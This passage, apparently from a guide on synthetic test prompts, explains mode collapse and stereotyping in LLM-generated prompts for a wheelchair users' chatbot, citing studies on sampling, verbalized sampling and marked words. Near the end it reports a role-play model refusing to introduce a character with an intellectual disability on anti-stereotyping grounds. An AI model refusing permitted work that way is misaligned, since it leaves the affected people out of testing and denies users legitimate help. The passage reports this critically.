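Unbiased raters wouldn't solve the problem. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) start from the same exponential solution and point out that tiny differences in reward are enough to cause it. If the base model is equally likely to write two prompts and β is 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 makes the higher-reward prompt about 22,000 times as likely as the other after training. If the rewards are equal, training doesn't change the base model's ratio between the prompts, so a rare prompt stays rare whatever β is. In this account, typicality bias is one source of reward gaps, and a weak KL penalty magnifies the effect of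 any gap.

Papers disagree somewhat about the KL penalty's role. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards mode collapse comes from maximising average reward, which a model can do by always giving one top-scoring answer, and that the penalty only counteracts this pressure. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option the base model could produce keeps a nonzero probability. The proof is compatible with the other results, since one chance in 22,000 is nonzero, but a developer who generates 240 prompts will almost certainly not see an option that rare.

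All of this describes what training would produce if it fully succeeded. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured which stages of training reduce variety in practice. They sampled 16 answers per request on 15 tasks from Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish a copy after each stage. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

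| Version | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety in SFT, when it imitated about 2.3 million answers from just two other models. Nobody ranks answers at that stage, so typicality bias can't be directly responsible, although the two teachers may have passed on a narrowness of their own. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and lost less in SFT, but more in preference training. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept nearly everything, so that kind of training doesn't always cause much collapse. (It had no reward for creative writing, however, and therefore little reason to change how the model tells a story.)

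Some of the lost variety was only mistakes, especially on one set of programming exercises, where 38% of the drop remained when the researchers counted correct answers alone. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained. The losses were also easy to overlook when wording became more varied. In Think's stories, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

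The lighthouse stories don't fit the typicality account well, because it predicts that a trained model will exaggerate what was already common, and the name Elias was rare. It occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories but 2.7 times in a collection of contemporary novels, and it is about as rare in the web text that Olmo 3 learned from. Hamilton and Mimno searched the model's post-training data and found 78,958 stories, of which only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3% of the stories used in SFT to 8% in preference training and 11% in reinforcement learning. They speculate that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which leaves the harmless lighthouse keeper. Nobody has tested this yet. If it's right, a small number of inoffensive training examples about disability could similarly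 influence what a generator writes for wheelchair users.

Models also repeat themselves for a simpler reason, however they were trained. Each call to a generator normally starts with an empty conversation, so the model has no record of what it has already written. Lingo and Chhajer requested items in 200 batches of five. In the last 50 batches, 34% of exam questions closely matched one from the first 50 batches, compared with 8.4% of creative-writing prompts and 4% of packaging ideas. Later batches look more repetitive because they draw on the same probabilities as earlier ones and there are more earlier items to match. Lingo and Chhajer call this a progressive loss of diversity, although the model does not change between batches.

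### A million poems

The missing variety is recoverable only if it is still in the model. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) looked for it by combining 15 poetic forms with 248 topics. They had 19 models each write a request for every combination, then gave the requests to 16 models, which wrote about 1.13 million poems.

As expected, the poems were repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all the rhymes a model used. In 1,442 published poems by people, the most common 1% made up 12%. This comparison is rough because each model wrote about 50 times as many poems as the human collection contains, and the top 1% tends to take a larger share as a collection grows. But the models also used rare rhymes. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different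 words, and the one with the largest rhymed 6,929.

Much of the variety therefore survives post-training at low probability, and a developer may be able to elicit it without retraining the model. Rhymes are a favourable case, though, because training data contains an enormous number of them and probably very few accounts of a loaner wheelchair that doesn't fit through a bathroom door.

### Turning up the temperature

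Raising the *temperature* reverses the collapse only in the example above. Temperature is a setting $T$ that raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ before the software draws one. If collapse has squared the base model's probabilities, as in the α = β column, setting $T$ to 2 takes the square root and restores 50%, 30% and 20% exactly. In a real model, temperature acts on tokens instead of whole situations, and it flattens differences in quality as well as familiarity, so nonsense also becomes more likely.

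*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models and found two obstacles to varied output. First, valid tokens are mixed with invalid ones far down the ranking, so no cutoff separates them cleanly. Second, the models concentrate probability on a few top tokens, followed by a very long tail. Each invalid token in the tail is unlikely, but there are so many that they receive much of the probability that a higher temperature takes from the top tokens.

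Common filters are meant to remove the bad part of the tail. *Top-k* keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, *top-p* keeps the most likely tokens up to a set total probability, and *min-p* drops any token that is far less likely than the top one. The researchers tuned the temperature and each filter to get the most variety while keeping at least 80% of outputs valid. The average difference in meaning between outputs was 0.25 with either no filter or top-p, 0.29 with min-p and 0.33 with top-k. It reached 0.40 with an artificial "oracle", which allowed only valid tokens at the first two steps and then let the model continue normally. The spreads are wide, at 0.11 to 0.15, but the oracle's higher score suggests that there are valid alternatives which ordinary sampling can't pick out.

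The losses multiply as a text gets longer. In the researchers' simplified mathematical model, requiring almost perfectly valid output at least halves the effective share of valid texts at every point where the text could branch. After ten such points, at most about 0.1% would be left, and a prompt of two or three sentences has many more than ten.

### Asking for several at once

Zhang and colleagues leave the sampling alone and change the request. A collapsed model answers a request for one joke about coffee with its likeliest joke, but its likeliest *list* of five jokes contains five different ones. *Verbalized sampling* asks for five responses together with the probability of each, on the theory that the likeliest answer to such a request will resemble the spread of text that the base model learned. Averaged over several models, the variety scores (out of 100) were:

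| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| List of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| List of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

These are large gains for a one-sentence change, but the plain list accounts for most of them: 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports lower coverage with verbalized sampling than with a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage within 100 answers with the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. A small Llama model reached 92% and 89%. The association's developer should ask for prompts in lists, but may not gain anything by also asking for probabilities.

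The stated probabilities also shouldn't be taken literally. Lingo and Chhajer had a model rate how likely another model would be to produce each of 1,000 ideas, then measured how far each idea lay from the centre of the set. The correlation was −0.065, which is in the expected direction but very weak.

In the test closest to the association's needs, Zhang and colleagues took real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to a children's charity, and had models play the second person. With verbalized sampling, the amounts donated came closer to the real ones, and the simulated people sometimes resisted or changed their minds. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on the real conversations, although its language remained more complex than people's. However, as in Mehri and colleagues' study, the models didn't have to choose the subject.

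Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse can't be undone at inference time alone, but their evidence is narrower than that claim. They found that switching off the model's written reasoning made its answers less accurate but no more varied, and they didn't test lists or verbalized sampling. In *Verbalized Sampling*, that method recovered about 67% of the base model's variety, so some of the variety can evidently be restored without retraining, though restoring all of it may require retraining.

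### Topic lists and memory

A developer can also choose the situation and rule for each prompt instead of leaving them to the generator. The seven kinds of situation and the association's twelve rules give 84 combinations, and about 29 prompts for each makes 2,400. This guarantees some repair prompts, however unlikely the generator was to write them. It's the most dependable remedy here for coverage because it sets the shares $q_i$ directly.

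The generator still repeats itself within each combination. The million poems came from such a grid, but the Ministral models opened 17% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". When asked for a haiku about incarceration, two models from different families began with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". Adding attributes such as town, job and type of chair divides the combinations further, and a persona combines many such attributes in one description.

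If the generator also writes the list of headings, mode collapse affects them too, and the list may contain five versions of "accessible travel" and no "wheelchair repair". A developer can do better by drawing headings from repair services' complaint pages or insurers' forms, but only for problems that people have written down somewhere the developer thinks to look.

Keeping a record of ideas across batches is meant to reduce repetition within a heading. Lingo and Chhajer's system, *Dynamic Context Evolution*, stores an embedding of every accepted idea and rejects any new idea whose similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.85. It also discards ideas that the model rates as at least 10% likely to occur to another model. Before each batch, the system updates the instruction with recent ideas, overused themes and neglected categories, and adds a twist, such as asking the model to reverse a common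 assumption.

On packaging ideas, near-duplicates between early and late batches fell from an average of 5.6% to zero, at a cost of about 50 cents per 1,000 candidates. The zero was practically guaranteed, since the filter rejects exactly what the score counts. The number of distinct idea clusters is more informative. In one run, plain generation ended with 2 clusters, the duplicate filter alone with 9, the rewritten instructions alone with 17 and the full system with 18. Most of the gain seems to come from telling the generator what it had neglected. But the counts are unstable. Plain generation reached 14 and 17 clusters in two other runs, and it produced more clusters than the full system when the researchers allowed smaller ones.

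The filter for obvious ideas would be a mistake for the association. It would have removed 852 of 1,000 packaging ideas, and 826 of those removed were not duplicates. An inventor may be glad to lose obvious ideas, but a wheelchair user's flat tyre is a common problem as well as an obvious one. The neglected categories also need care, because the model made up 707 different category labels in the packaging run, which kept 950 ideas. A category was therefore often "neglected" only because the model had used a new name for something.

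Keeping a running record of what a model has already used reduces repetition more than a fixed list of things to avoid. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested ways to stop 20 models from reusing the same names in 44,782 stories. Banning favourites such as Elara and Elias moved the repetition to other names and more than halved the share of names that real people have. Asking for several sets of names with probabilities, then using a running count of past names to choose among them, cut the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Similarly, a developer who bans prompts about ramps might get a set of prompts about lifts.

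### Retraining the generator

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that collapse is not inherent in language models. The paper measures collapse by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, $C(p)=\sum_i p_i^2$, and divides the model's value by the value for people. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means collapse. In the α = β example, $C$ rises from 0.38 to 0.50, a ratio of about 1.3.

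The researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of human variety on every survey. Training on fewer examples sometimes moved a model further from human variety, and one model that started close to it reached a ratio of 2.2 before recovering. On programming problems, two of the models started more varied than people, and fine-tuning corrected that too.

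They also prove why enough data must work. If $p$ is the distribution of people's answers and $q$ the model's, then

$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)},$$

so a model whose answers closely follow people's must have similar variety. The converse doesn't hold. If people's answers split 50%, 30% and 20% and a model's split 20%, 30% and 50% over the same options, both have a $C$ of 0.38 and the ratio is a perfect 1.

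This remedy needs community input because the examples have to come from the people the model will imitate. The association has 60 prompts, far fewer than the 3,000 answers in the surveys, and it is harder for a model to learn what people would ask a chatbot than which survey option they would choose.

A developer who controls preference training could change the reward instead. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the base model rarely gives. If $y$ is one of these and $z$ is an equally good answer that the base model gives often, adding $\beta\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ to the reward for $y$ makes the two equally likely at the optimum. In their tests on language and chemistry models, this increased variety without lowering quality. The method requires a reliable way to score how good answers are, which for a community's prompts means knowing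 which situations are real.

### Situations the model rates as improbable

Fully reversing mode collapse would only restore the base model's probabilities, which reflect how often people write about a topic in its training text. Suppose repairs make up 25% of members' messages but only 1% of the prompts the base model would write on their behalf. Without mode collapse, two or three of 240 generated prompts would be about repairs, while matching members' proportions would take 60. If mode collapse lowered the probability of a prompt about repairs to 1 in 2,500, the developer would have to generate about 7,500 prompts for a 95% chance of getting at least one. Someone would then have to find it among the other unusual prompts, many of which would make no sense.

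If a model can write about a situation but rarely does, naming the situation is far more efficient than sampling more widely. A generator given the heading "repair shop won't give a date" doesn't have to produce that situation by chance. Less specific changes of context can also help. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), having a model reason in different languages broadened the cultural knowledge and values its answers covered.

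Neither approach can supply what the model never learned. For example, a town's only repair depot might lend out chairs only on Tuesdays, so members who work that day go without. A generator might happen to combine a depot, a loaner and a work schedule in a similar prompt, but the developer couldn't tell whether it matched a real situation. The Good–Turing estimate wouldn't reveal the gap either. Applied to generated prompts, it estimates how much the generator could still write that it hasn't yet written, so it may fall to zero even while only the members know the depot's opening hours.

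## When is a generated scenario a stereotype?

A set of prompts can be stereotyped even if each prompt is realistic. A wheelchair user who can't get into a restaurant is a realistic scenario, and one such prompt in a hundred would not be a problem. But 70% of the prompts from the association's generator are about access and travel, compared with 15% of those from members. Together, the generated prompts portray wheelchair users as people who spend their days dealing with barriers.

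A single prompt can also be a stereotype if it implies that everyone in the group shares a trait. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) showed people in India model-written stories about their own regions. One story called filter coffee "a staple in every South Indian household". A participant replied that South Indians do drink coffee, though not always filter coffee, and that many prefer tea. The problem is mostly the word "every", since a story about one character who drinks filter coffee implies nothing about other South Indians. The prompt "Since I obviously can't work in a wheelchair, how do I fill my days?" has the same fault, because it implies that no wheelchair user can work, which wheelchair users would notice.

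### Stereotypes, true generalisations and generic prompts

Researchers define stereotypes in various ways. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) defines them as traits that people broadly associate with a group in ways that reinforce existing social hierarchies. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) argues that definitions of such harms are often under-specified. For a set of prompts, it helps to compare how large a share a scenario makes up of what other people ask, what members ask and what the generator writes. The example below is invented.

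| Kind of situation | Other people | Members | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and travel | 5% | 15% | 70% |
| Repairs | 3% | 25% | 0% |
| Health | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Wheelchair users ask about access three times as often as other people do, so it is accurate to generalise that they ask about it more. In the generated prompts they ask 14 times as often, which exaggerates a true difference into a stereotype. Members ask about health as often as other people do, so there is no true difference for the generator to exaggerate. The generated prompts never mention repairs, the topic that most distinguishes members from other people, presumably because outsiders notice ramps and seldom think about casters. Participants in *TALES* similarly complained that the stories relied on what outsiders already know about a place, and one said, "I would say the writer is not from India."

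Models can greatly exaggerate real differences between groups. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected stories from five models in 2023. Claude 2.0 cast characters named Juan as struggling students 1,380 times and as a star student once. No real gap in school results comes close to that, so it is a poor defence to say that the model only reflects reality.

Generic content is a separate fault from stereotyping. "How do I write a complaint letter?" doesn't stereotype wheelchair users, but it also has no particular person or problem in it. "How do I cope with inaccessible buildings?" is both generic and stereotyped. A generator can therefore avoid stereotypes by being vague, and the main experiment in *TALES* found some sign of this. Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 people from 71 Indian regions, and each read five stories set in a place they knew well and marked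 whatever was wrong. The six models differed in how many mistakes they made and how many culturally specific items, such as foods, clothes and rituals, they mentioned. Llama 3.3 had the fewest mistakes per story, 3.5, but also the fewest specific items, about 46. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3.9 mistakes and 87 specific items, so a model can be specific without making many more mistakes.

The readers marked 2,925 problems in 540 stories, or 5.4 per story, and found at least one in 88% of stories. These figures cover seven categories of problem, including clichés, spelling, logic and geography, so they don't measure how often the stories stereotyped. Language errors were the most common problem in the stories written in Indian languages. The instructions also encouraged clichés, for example by specifying a tourist who learns a family's unfamiliar traditions.

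When the researchers turned the marked mistakes into quiz questions, the models answered 77% of the English ones correctly, so they often had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when generating. Likewise, a generator that can explain wheelchair repair might never write a prompt about it.

### Finding the words that mark a group

"A doctor" and "a disabled doctor" differ in what linguists call *markedness*. The second phrase names a group, while the first leaves readers to assume the default. Cheng and colleagues used this idea to look for stereotypes without drawing up a list of them in advance. For the association, their *marked words* method would work like this:

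1. The generator writes 240 prompts from "a wheelchair user" and 240 from "a person", with otherwise identical instructions.
2. Software counts how often each word appears in each set.
3. It calculates a score for each word, which is high if the word is much more common in the wheelchair users' prompts than chance would explain.
4. The developer keeps the words that score above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. For a group that combines two identities, such as Black women, the method compares the texts with those about white people and those about men, and keeps only words that pass both tests.

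The score is a weighted log-odds ratio, which political scientists had developed to compare the vocabulary of opposing sides. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be a word's counts in the two sets, $N_1$ and $N_2$ the sets' total words, and $g$ the word's count in a background collection of $G$ words. Then

$$z = \frac{\ln\dfrac{c_1+g}{N_1+G-c_1-g}-\ln\dfrac{c_2+g}{N_2+G-c_2-g}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_1+g}+\dfrac{1}{c_2+g}}}.$$

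The top line measures how much the word's odds differ between the sets, and the bottom line is roughly the uncertainty in that difference. Suppose each set has 6,000 words and the background has 10,000. "Accessible" appears 90 times in the wheelchair users' prompts, 3 times in the others and 10 times in the background, so it scores 6.9. "Bill" appears once, 9 times and 10 times, and scores −1.4, which is too small to count. Without the background it would have scored −2.1. The background moves the scores of rare words closer to zero, because a gap of a few uses may be luck. Up to 25 of every 1,000 words could still pass the threshold by chance, so the words at the top of the list are the most reliable.

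Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions of imagined people, covering 15 combinations of race and gender. Words like "petite", "delicate" and "almond-shaped" distinguished the descriptions of Asian women, while "strength" and "resilience" distinguished those of Black women. None of the most distinctive words was negative, so a filter for insults would have missed them all. An existing list of stereotypes about Black people also worked poorly. GPT-3.5's descriptions of white characters contained more words from the list than its descriptions of Black characters did, because the list included compliments like "tall" and "athletic".

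But a marked word isn't necessarily a stereotype. "Cushion" and "caster" would also stand out in prompts that members wrote themselves. The developer can check for this by running the method again to compare the generated prompts with members' own. If "accessible" is still too common in the generated prompts, the generator is exaggerating. If "caster" is far more common in members' prompts, the generator has left something out.

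*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions generated by models. In the study, 126 people in the United States each answered six questions about themselves, such as what an average day was like, giving 756 answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as 1,512 imagined people modelled on the participants. Some instructions gave only a race, and others added details, up to a full profile with age, gender, job, nationality and relationship status.

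The words that marked the models' Hispanic characters included "abuela", "salsa" and "heritage", while those for their white characters included "town", "hiking" and "work". Real people of every race mostly used ordinary words like "people", "like" and "work". In a preprint of the study, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues print one participant's answer beside the models' versions. The participant, a Black woman who manages engineering projects, wrote about raising five children alone, volunteering, and spending too much time in doctors' offices, whereas GPT-4o, given her full profile, wrote about resilience.

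The generated characters were also more alike than the real participants. On a scale that seems to run from 0 to 2, people's answers scored 1.91 for variety of meaning, while the models' answers scored 1.62 when given only a race and 1.71 when given a full profile. With race alone, white characters scored 1.68 and Asian characters scored 1.11, although real Asian participants scored 1.86.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models because their instructions always mentioned race, whereas the survey only asked people to describe themselves. People also have trouble writing as someone else. In an earlier experiment that Cheng and colleagues used for comparison, participants who imagined being Black produced more stereotypes than Black participants describing themselves. But these conditions always apply to a model that generates a community's prompts, because it has to be told whose prompts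 to write and has no life experience to draw on.

### Bringing every topic back to the wheelchair

A generated set of prompts can cover work, health and family and still focus on a single trait. "As a wheelchair user, how do I ask my old manager for a reference?" would count as a work prompt, although the wheelchair has nothing to do with the question. One such prompt is harmless, since people do mention irrelevant facts about themselves. But if every prompt mentions a wheelchair, the set suggests that wheelchair users never think about anything else.

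Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Unequal Voices*, measured this for queer people. They put six open models into conversations in five settings, using 20 descriptions of queer people (such as "trans man") and 12 of other people (such as "straight woman" or just "person"). In some conversations the model spoke as the person described, and in others it spoke to them. A smaller model then judged whether each reply mentioned or implied that person's gender or sexuality. The results for Llama 3.3 were:

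| Setting | Speaking as a queer person | As another person | Speaking to a queer person | To another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 87.3% | 29.7% | 33.8% | 16.3% |
| Seeing a doctor | 72.6% | 2.4% | 30.6% | 0.1% |
| Work | 63.6% | 2.7% | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| Renting a home | 51.2% | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Letter of recommendation | 43.7% | 0.2% | 24.6% | 42.5% |

The gap was much larger when the model spoke as the person, which is what a generator does when it writes a member's prompt. This probably isn't just because any writer told "you are a trans man talking to your landlord" would assume that being trans matters to the scene. Nine of the 12 other descriptions also named a gender identity or sexuality, as in "cis man", and the model hardly ever brought those up with a landlord. Individual figures are less certain, because the judge was a small model and the 42.5% in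 the last row looks odd, but only a very bad judge would produce the rest of the table by mistake.

The medical conversations resembled what Ghosal and colleagues, following earlier research on clinics, call *trans broken arm syndrome*, in which trans patients with an unrelated complaint are asked about their transition. The equivalent for the association would be a prompt in which a wheelchair user asks which hay fever tablets cause drowsiness and includes two sentences about a spinal injury.

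### Hardship, resilience and praise

Models often add a story about the identity they are asked to represent. When Llama 3.3 answered everyday questions as a queer person, 71% of its replies implied that the speaker belonged to a marginalised group, compared with under 1% when it answered as other people. Asked about holiday plans, its transgender character was anxious about family, while its unlabelled "person" looked forward to skiing. A similar case in the association's set would be a request for help with a wedding toast that became a worry about the steps at the venue.

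Resilience is a positive version of the same stereotype. Cheng and colleagues object that praising people for their strength makes the conditions that require it seem normal. In a prompt, it also changes what the chatbot has to do. "How can I stay positive while my chair is at the repair shop?" calls for encouragement, which chatbots readily give. The member in the earlier example wanted to know what she could make the shop do. A chatbot could answer the first prompt well and still be useless for her question.

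Disability scholars have named several related habits, and in *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) looked for eight of them in 2,820 generated conversations between hiring managers. *Inspiration porn* presents someone as admirable mainly for being disabled, *superhumanization* credits them with extraordinary abilities because of their disability, and *technoableism* treats technology as a way to fix them. At least one of the eight appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, yet widely used safety tools flagged nothing. The percentage is less shocking than it seems because one of the eight is a manager worrying about how parents or clients will react to a disabled employee, and real managers do worry about that.

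Models can also overcorrect by bringing up diversity and inclusion unprompted. Depending on the model, the words "respect", "diverse", "inclusive" and "fair" appeared between 5 and 31 times as often in Ghosal and colleagues' queer conversations as in the others. One generated landlord asked a man what he wanted in a flat, but greeted a trans man with a statement about welcoming all tenants. Similarly, a model might write a flattering prompt in which a wheelchair user asks how a book club can celebrate accessibility, and leave out the ordinary request for a novel to read on holiday.

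### From personas to prompts

The percentages from these studies can't be applied to the association's prompts. The studies used self-descriptions, stories and role-played conversations, not messages to a chatbot. People have more reason to talk about their identity when asked to describe themselves than when disputing a phone bill. The models are also one to three years old.

The general pattern probably carries over to prompts. Ghosal and colleagues' characters had ordinary business to discuss with a landlord or supervisor, and the gap was still large. A two-sentence question has little room for adjectives like "vibrant", so a stereotype in a prompt is more likely to show in the choice of topic. A community's own rules may encourage stereotyped topics. For example, "Treat the person as the authority on their own body and chair" is easiest to test with a prompt that mentions a body or a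 chair, so a generator that works through twelve such rules is pushed to mention one every time.

### When the hardship is real

Ghosal and colleagues argue that when stories about discrimination dominate, they narrow how others imagine queer people's lives, which also include routine conversations. They consider the objection that such stories are realistic, because queer employees in India are more likely than others to face discrimination at work. A generator's defender could make the same argument about wheelchair users, nearly all of whom encounter inaccessible buildings.

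A calculation makes the reply more precise. Suppose 80% of members meet an access problem in a given month, and each of them sends a chatbot three messages about it. If every member sends 20 messages a month, access accounts for

$$\frac{0.8 \times 3}{20} = 12\%$$

of the total. The share of *people* who face a hardship can be very high while the share of *messages* about it stays low, because people with a hardship still have bills, jobs and relatives. A generator that goes from "most wheelchair users face this" to "most of their prompts are about this" has confused the two.

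A developer looking for failures may still have good reason to include more prompts about a hardship than members send, provided the set also covers the rest of their lives. In the running example, 70% of the 2,400 prompts are about access. The other 720 would be enough to cover everything else, but they are all about work or health.

### When the set is too clean

Telling the generator to avoid stereotypes and show wheelchair users in a positive light could easily make the prompts worse. It would remove scenarios in which a landlord refuses a ramp, an employer withdraws an offer after seeing the wheelchair, or a stranger grabs its handles. A chatbot that tells wheelchair users to see things from the landlord's side would then pass every test, because none of the prompts would involve such a dispute.

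Even without instructions to do so, models tend to make a community's posts more positive than real ones. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared 1,080 social media posts that three models wrote as people with disabilities with 1,250 real posts from Reddit. Between 96% and 99.7% of each model's posts were positive in tone, while 53% of the real ones were negative. The words most typical of the models included "community", "inclusion" and "journey", while those typical of the real posts included "job", "pain", "doctor", "unemployed" and "denied".

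Part of this gap comes from the setting. The models had to introduce themselves, which people tend to do cheerfully, and about a sixth of the real posts came from a forum about depression. Forums about disability also attract posts about disability, so they are a poor guide to how often members think about other things. But the setting can't explain the whole gap, because a classifier found no sign of depression in any of GPT-4o-mini's posts, even those it wrote as a person with depression.

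A model can also avoid stereotyping people by refusing to write about them. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that HER-32B, a role-play model, sometimes declined to introduce a character with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping vulnerable groups. Cheng and colleagues recommend exploring refusal as an option, and it may be right for a generic request to describe "an Asian woman." But refusing to generate prompts would leave people with intellectual disabilities out of the set, so the chatbot would not be tested on what they ask.

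Comparing how often a topic appears in generated prompts and in members' own prompts is a better guide than judging the set's tone, because a grim set can exaggerate hardship and a pleasant one can hide it. If 6 of the 60 prompts from the association's members describe discrimination, then 150 of 240 generated prompts is far too many and zero is far too few. A developer could cut the 150 to about 24, the same 10% share, as long as those still include every kind of discrimination that members report.

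## How do generated prompts differ from those members write?

Even if a generated set contains the right share of prompts about discrimination, it can still be very different from members' prompts in topic, in how specific the details are, in form, and in how often the writers disclose their identity. These invented pairs show each difference for the wheelchair users.

| Difference | A member writes | A generator writes |
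|---|---|---|
| Topic | "insurer says my cushion is a 'comfort item', how do i appeal" | "How can I find wheelchair-friendly restaurants?" |
| Specificity | "The loaner is 3 cm too wide for my bathroom door." | "My replacement wheelchair isn't suitable for my home." |
| Form | "chair STILL at shop. what now" | "Could you please outline the steps for resolving a delayed repair?" |
| Disclosure | "which hay fever tablets don't make you sleepy" | "As a wheelchair user, which hay fever tablets should I take?" |

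Few researchers have compared generated prompts with messages that members actually sent to a chatbot. Most use a substitute, such as forum questions, survey answers or social media posts, so some of the differences they find may come from the substitute.

### Topics

The broadest comparison, by Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, covers 18 countries. The researchers took 4,455 questions on 16 topics, such as pets and politics, from Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer site that closed in 2021. They then told six models to assume they were from each country in turn and to write ten questions on every topic based on their "cultural context", which gave 2,880 questions per model. They call their method for comparing the human and model questions CUEST.

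The models wrote ten questions on every topic, so those questions can't show which topics a model would choose. The researchers therefore asked each model to rank the 16 topics by how much they would interest people in a given country. They ranked the topics for people by counting people's questions on each one, then compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

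| Model | Average correlation with people's ranking |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.16 |
| GPT-5 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o | −0.29 |

Taken at face value, the results show that most of the models did slightly worse than random guessing. All six ranked family and relationships first for both Argentina and Mexico. That was right for Argentina, where people asked most about family, followed by music and entertainment, but people in Mexico asked most about pets, travel and consumer electronics. Borah and colleagues conclude that models agree best with people whose interests match their country's stereotype.

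The conclusion is plausible, but the ranking of people's interests is not very reliable. Mexico had only 54 questions, or about three per topic, so pets may have come first by a question or two. For all nine countries with more than 300 questions, the published rankings list the top topics in alphabetical order (India's are arts, beauty, business and cars). Many topics probably tied, perhaps because the researchers capped the number of questions on each. If they did, the counts don't show what people asked about most. GPT-5's −0.22 is therefore weak evidence that it gets a country's interests backwards. Its topic lists are more informative, since it gave Argentina and Mexico the same top three.

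Borah and colleagues also say that models default to cultural stereotypes, but their test of this gave mixed results. They checked whether the wording of people's and models' questions fitted seven textbook claims about cultures, such as that Western societies are more individualist. People's questions clearly fitted two of the claims, Llama 3 8B's fitted three, and Claude Sonnet 4's, GPT-5's and Qwen3's fitted none.

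An older study, *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (Mori, Ignat and colleagues, 2024), had a more suitable group of people to compare with. The researchers had GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, write 3,120 posts about the main source of stress in a depressed person's life. The instructions specified one of four races and one of two genders. The researchers compared these posts, a dataset called HEADROOM, with an analysis of 2,607 survey answers from psychiatric patients describing their own biggest source of stress.

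By the researchers' count, eight of the 11 topics in GPT-3's posts, including work, money, health and school, also appeared in the patients' answers. Some of these matches are doubtful. For the family topic, the typical words in the two sets had a similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.75 for two random lists of words. The patients' words included "family" and "friends", while GPT-3's were "can", "stress", "deal", "lot" and "person".

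The patterns by race and gender partly matched. Health and relationships were more prominent for women in both sets, but money was a greater worry for women among the patients and for men in GPT-3's posts. GPT-3 also added topics that the analysis of patients' answers had not found: racism and police violence, especially for African American men, and deportation for Hispanic people. These fears are real, and Mori and colleagues cite research linking hostile police encounters to depressed mood. But GPT-3's instructions specified a race, whereas the patients had only been asked about stress. GPT-3 never mentioned suicide or self-harm, which often appear in real accounts of depression. The researchers suspect that restrictions on the model caused this. They had only the published results for the patients, not the answers themselves, so they couldn't test the differences between groups directly.

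Models can write about ordinary topics, but they tend to do so less when writing as a member of the community. In Bombieri and colleagues' study of social media posts, words like "career", "profession", "dinner" and "festival" were typical of what models wrote as "a person", compared with what they wrote as a person with a disability. Yet real posts by people with disabilities also covered many everyday matters, with "school", "money", "lawyer" and "debt" among their typical words.

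Evidence about young people is thinner. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) generated children's prompts to discuss with parents and had to filter out repetitive ones, such as the many in which teenagers wanted advice about friendships. The paper also reports, from earlier research and its own pilot interviews, that generated scenarios often lacked realism. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote every message in a safety test, and researchers checked whether each was plausible and sounded natural. No message came from a real adolescent, so the test can't identify the kinds of messages that adolescents write but the model didn't generate.

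### Too even instead of too narrow

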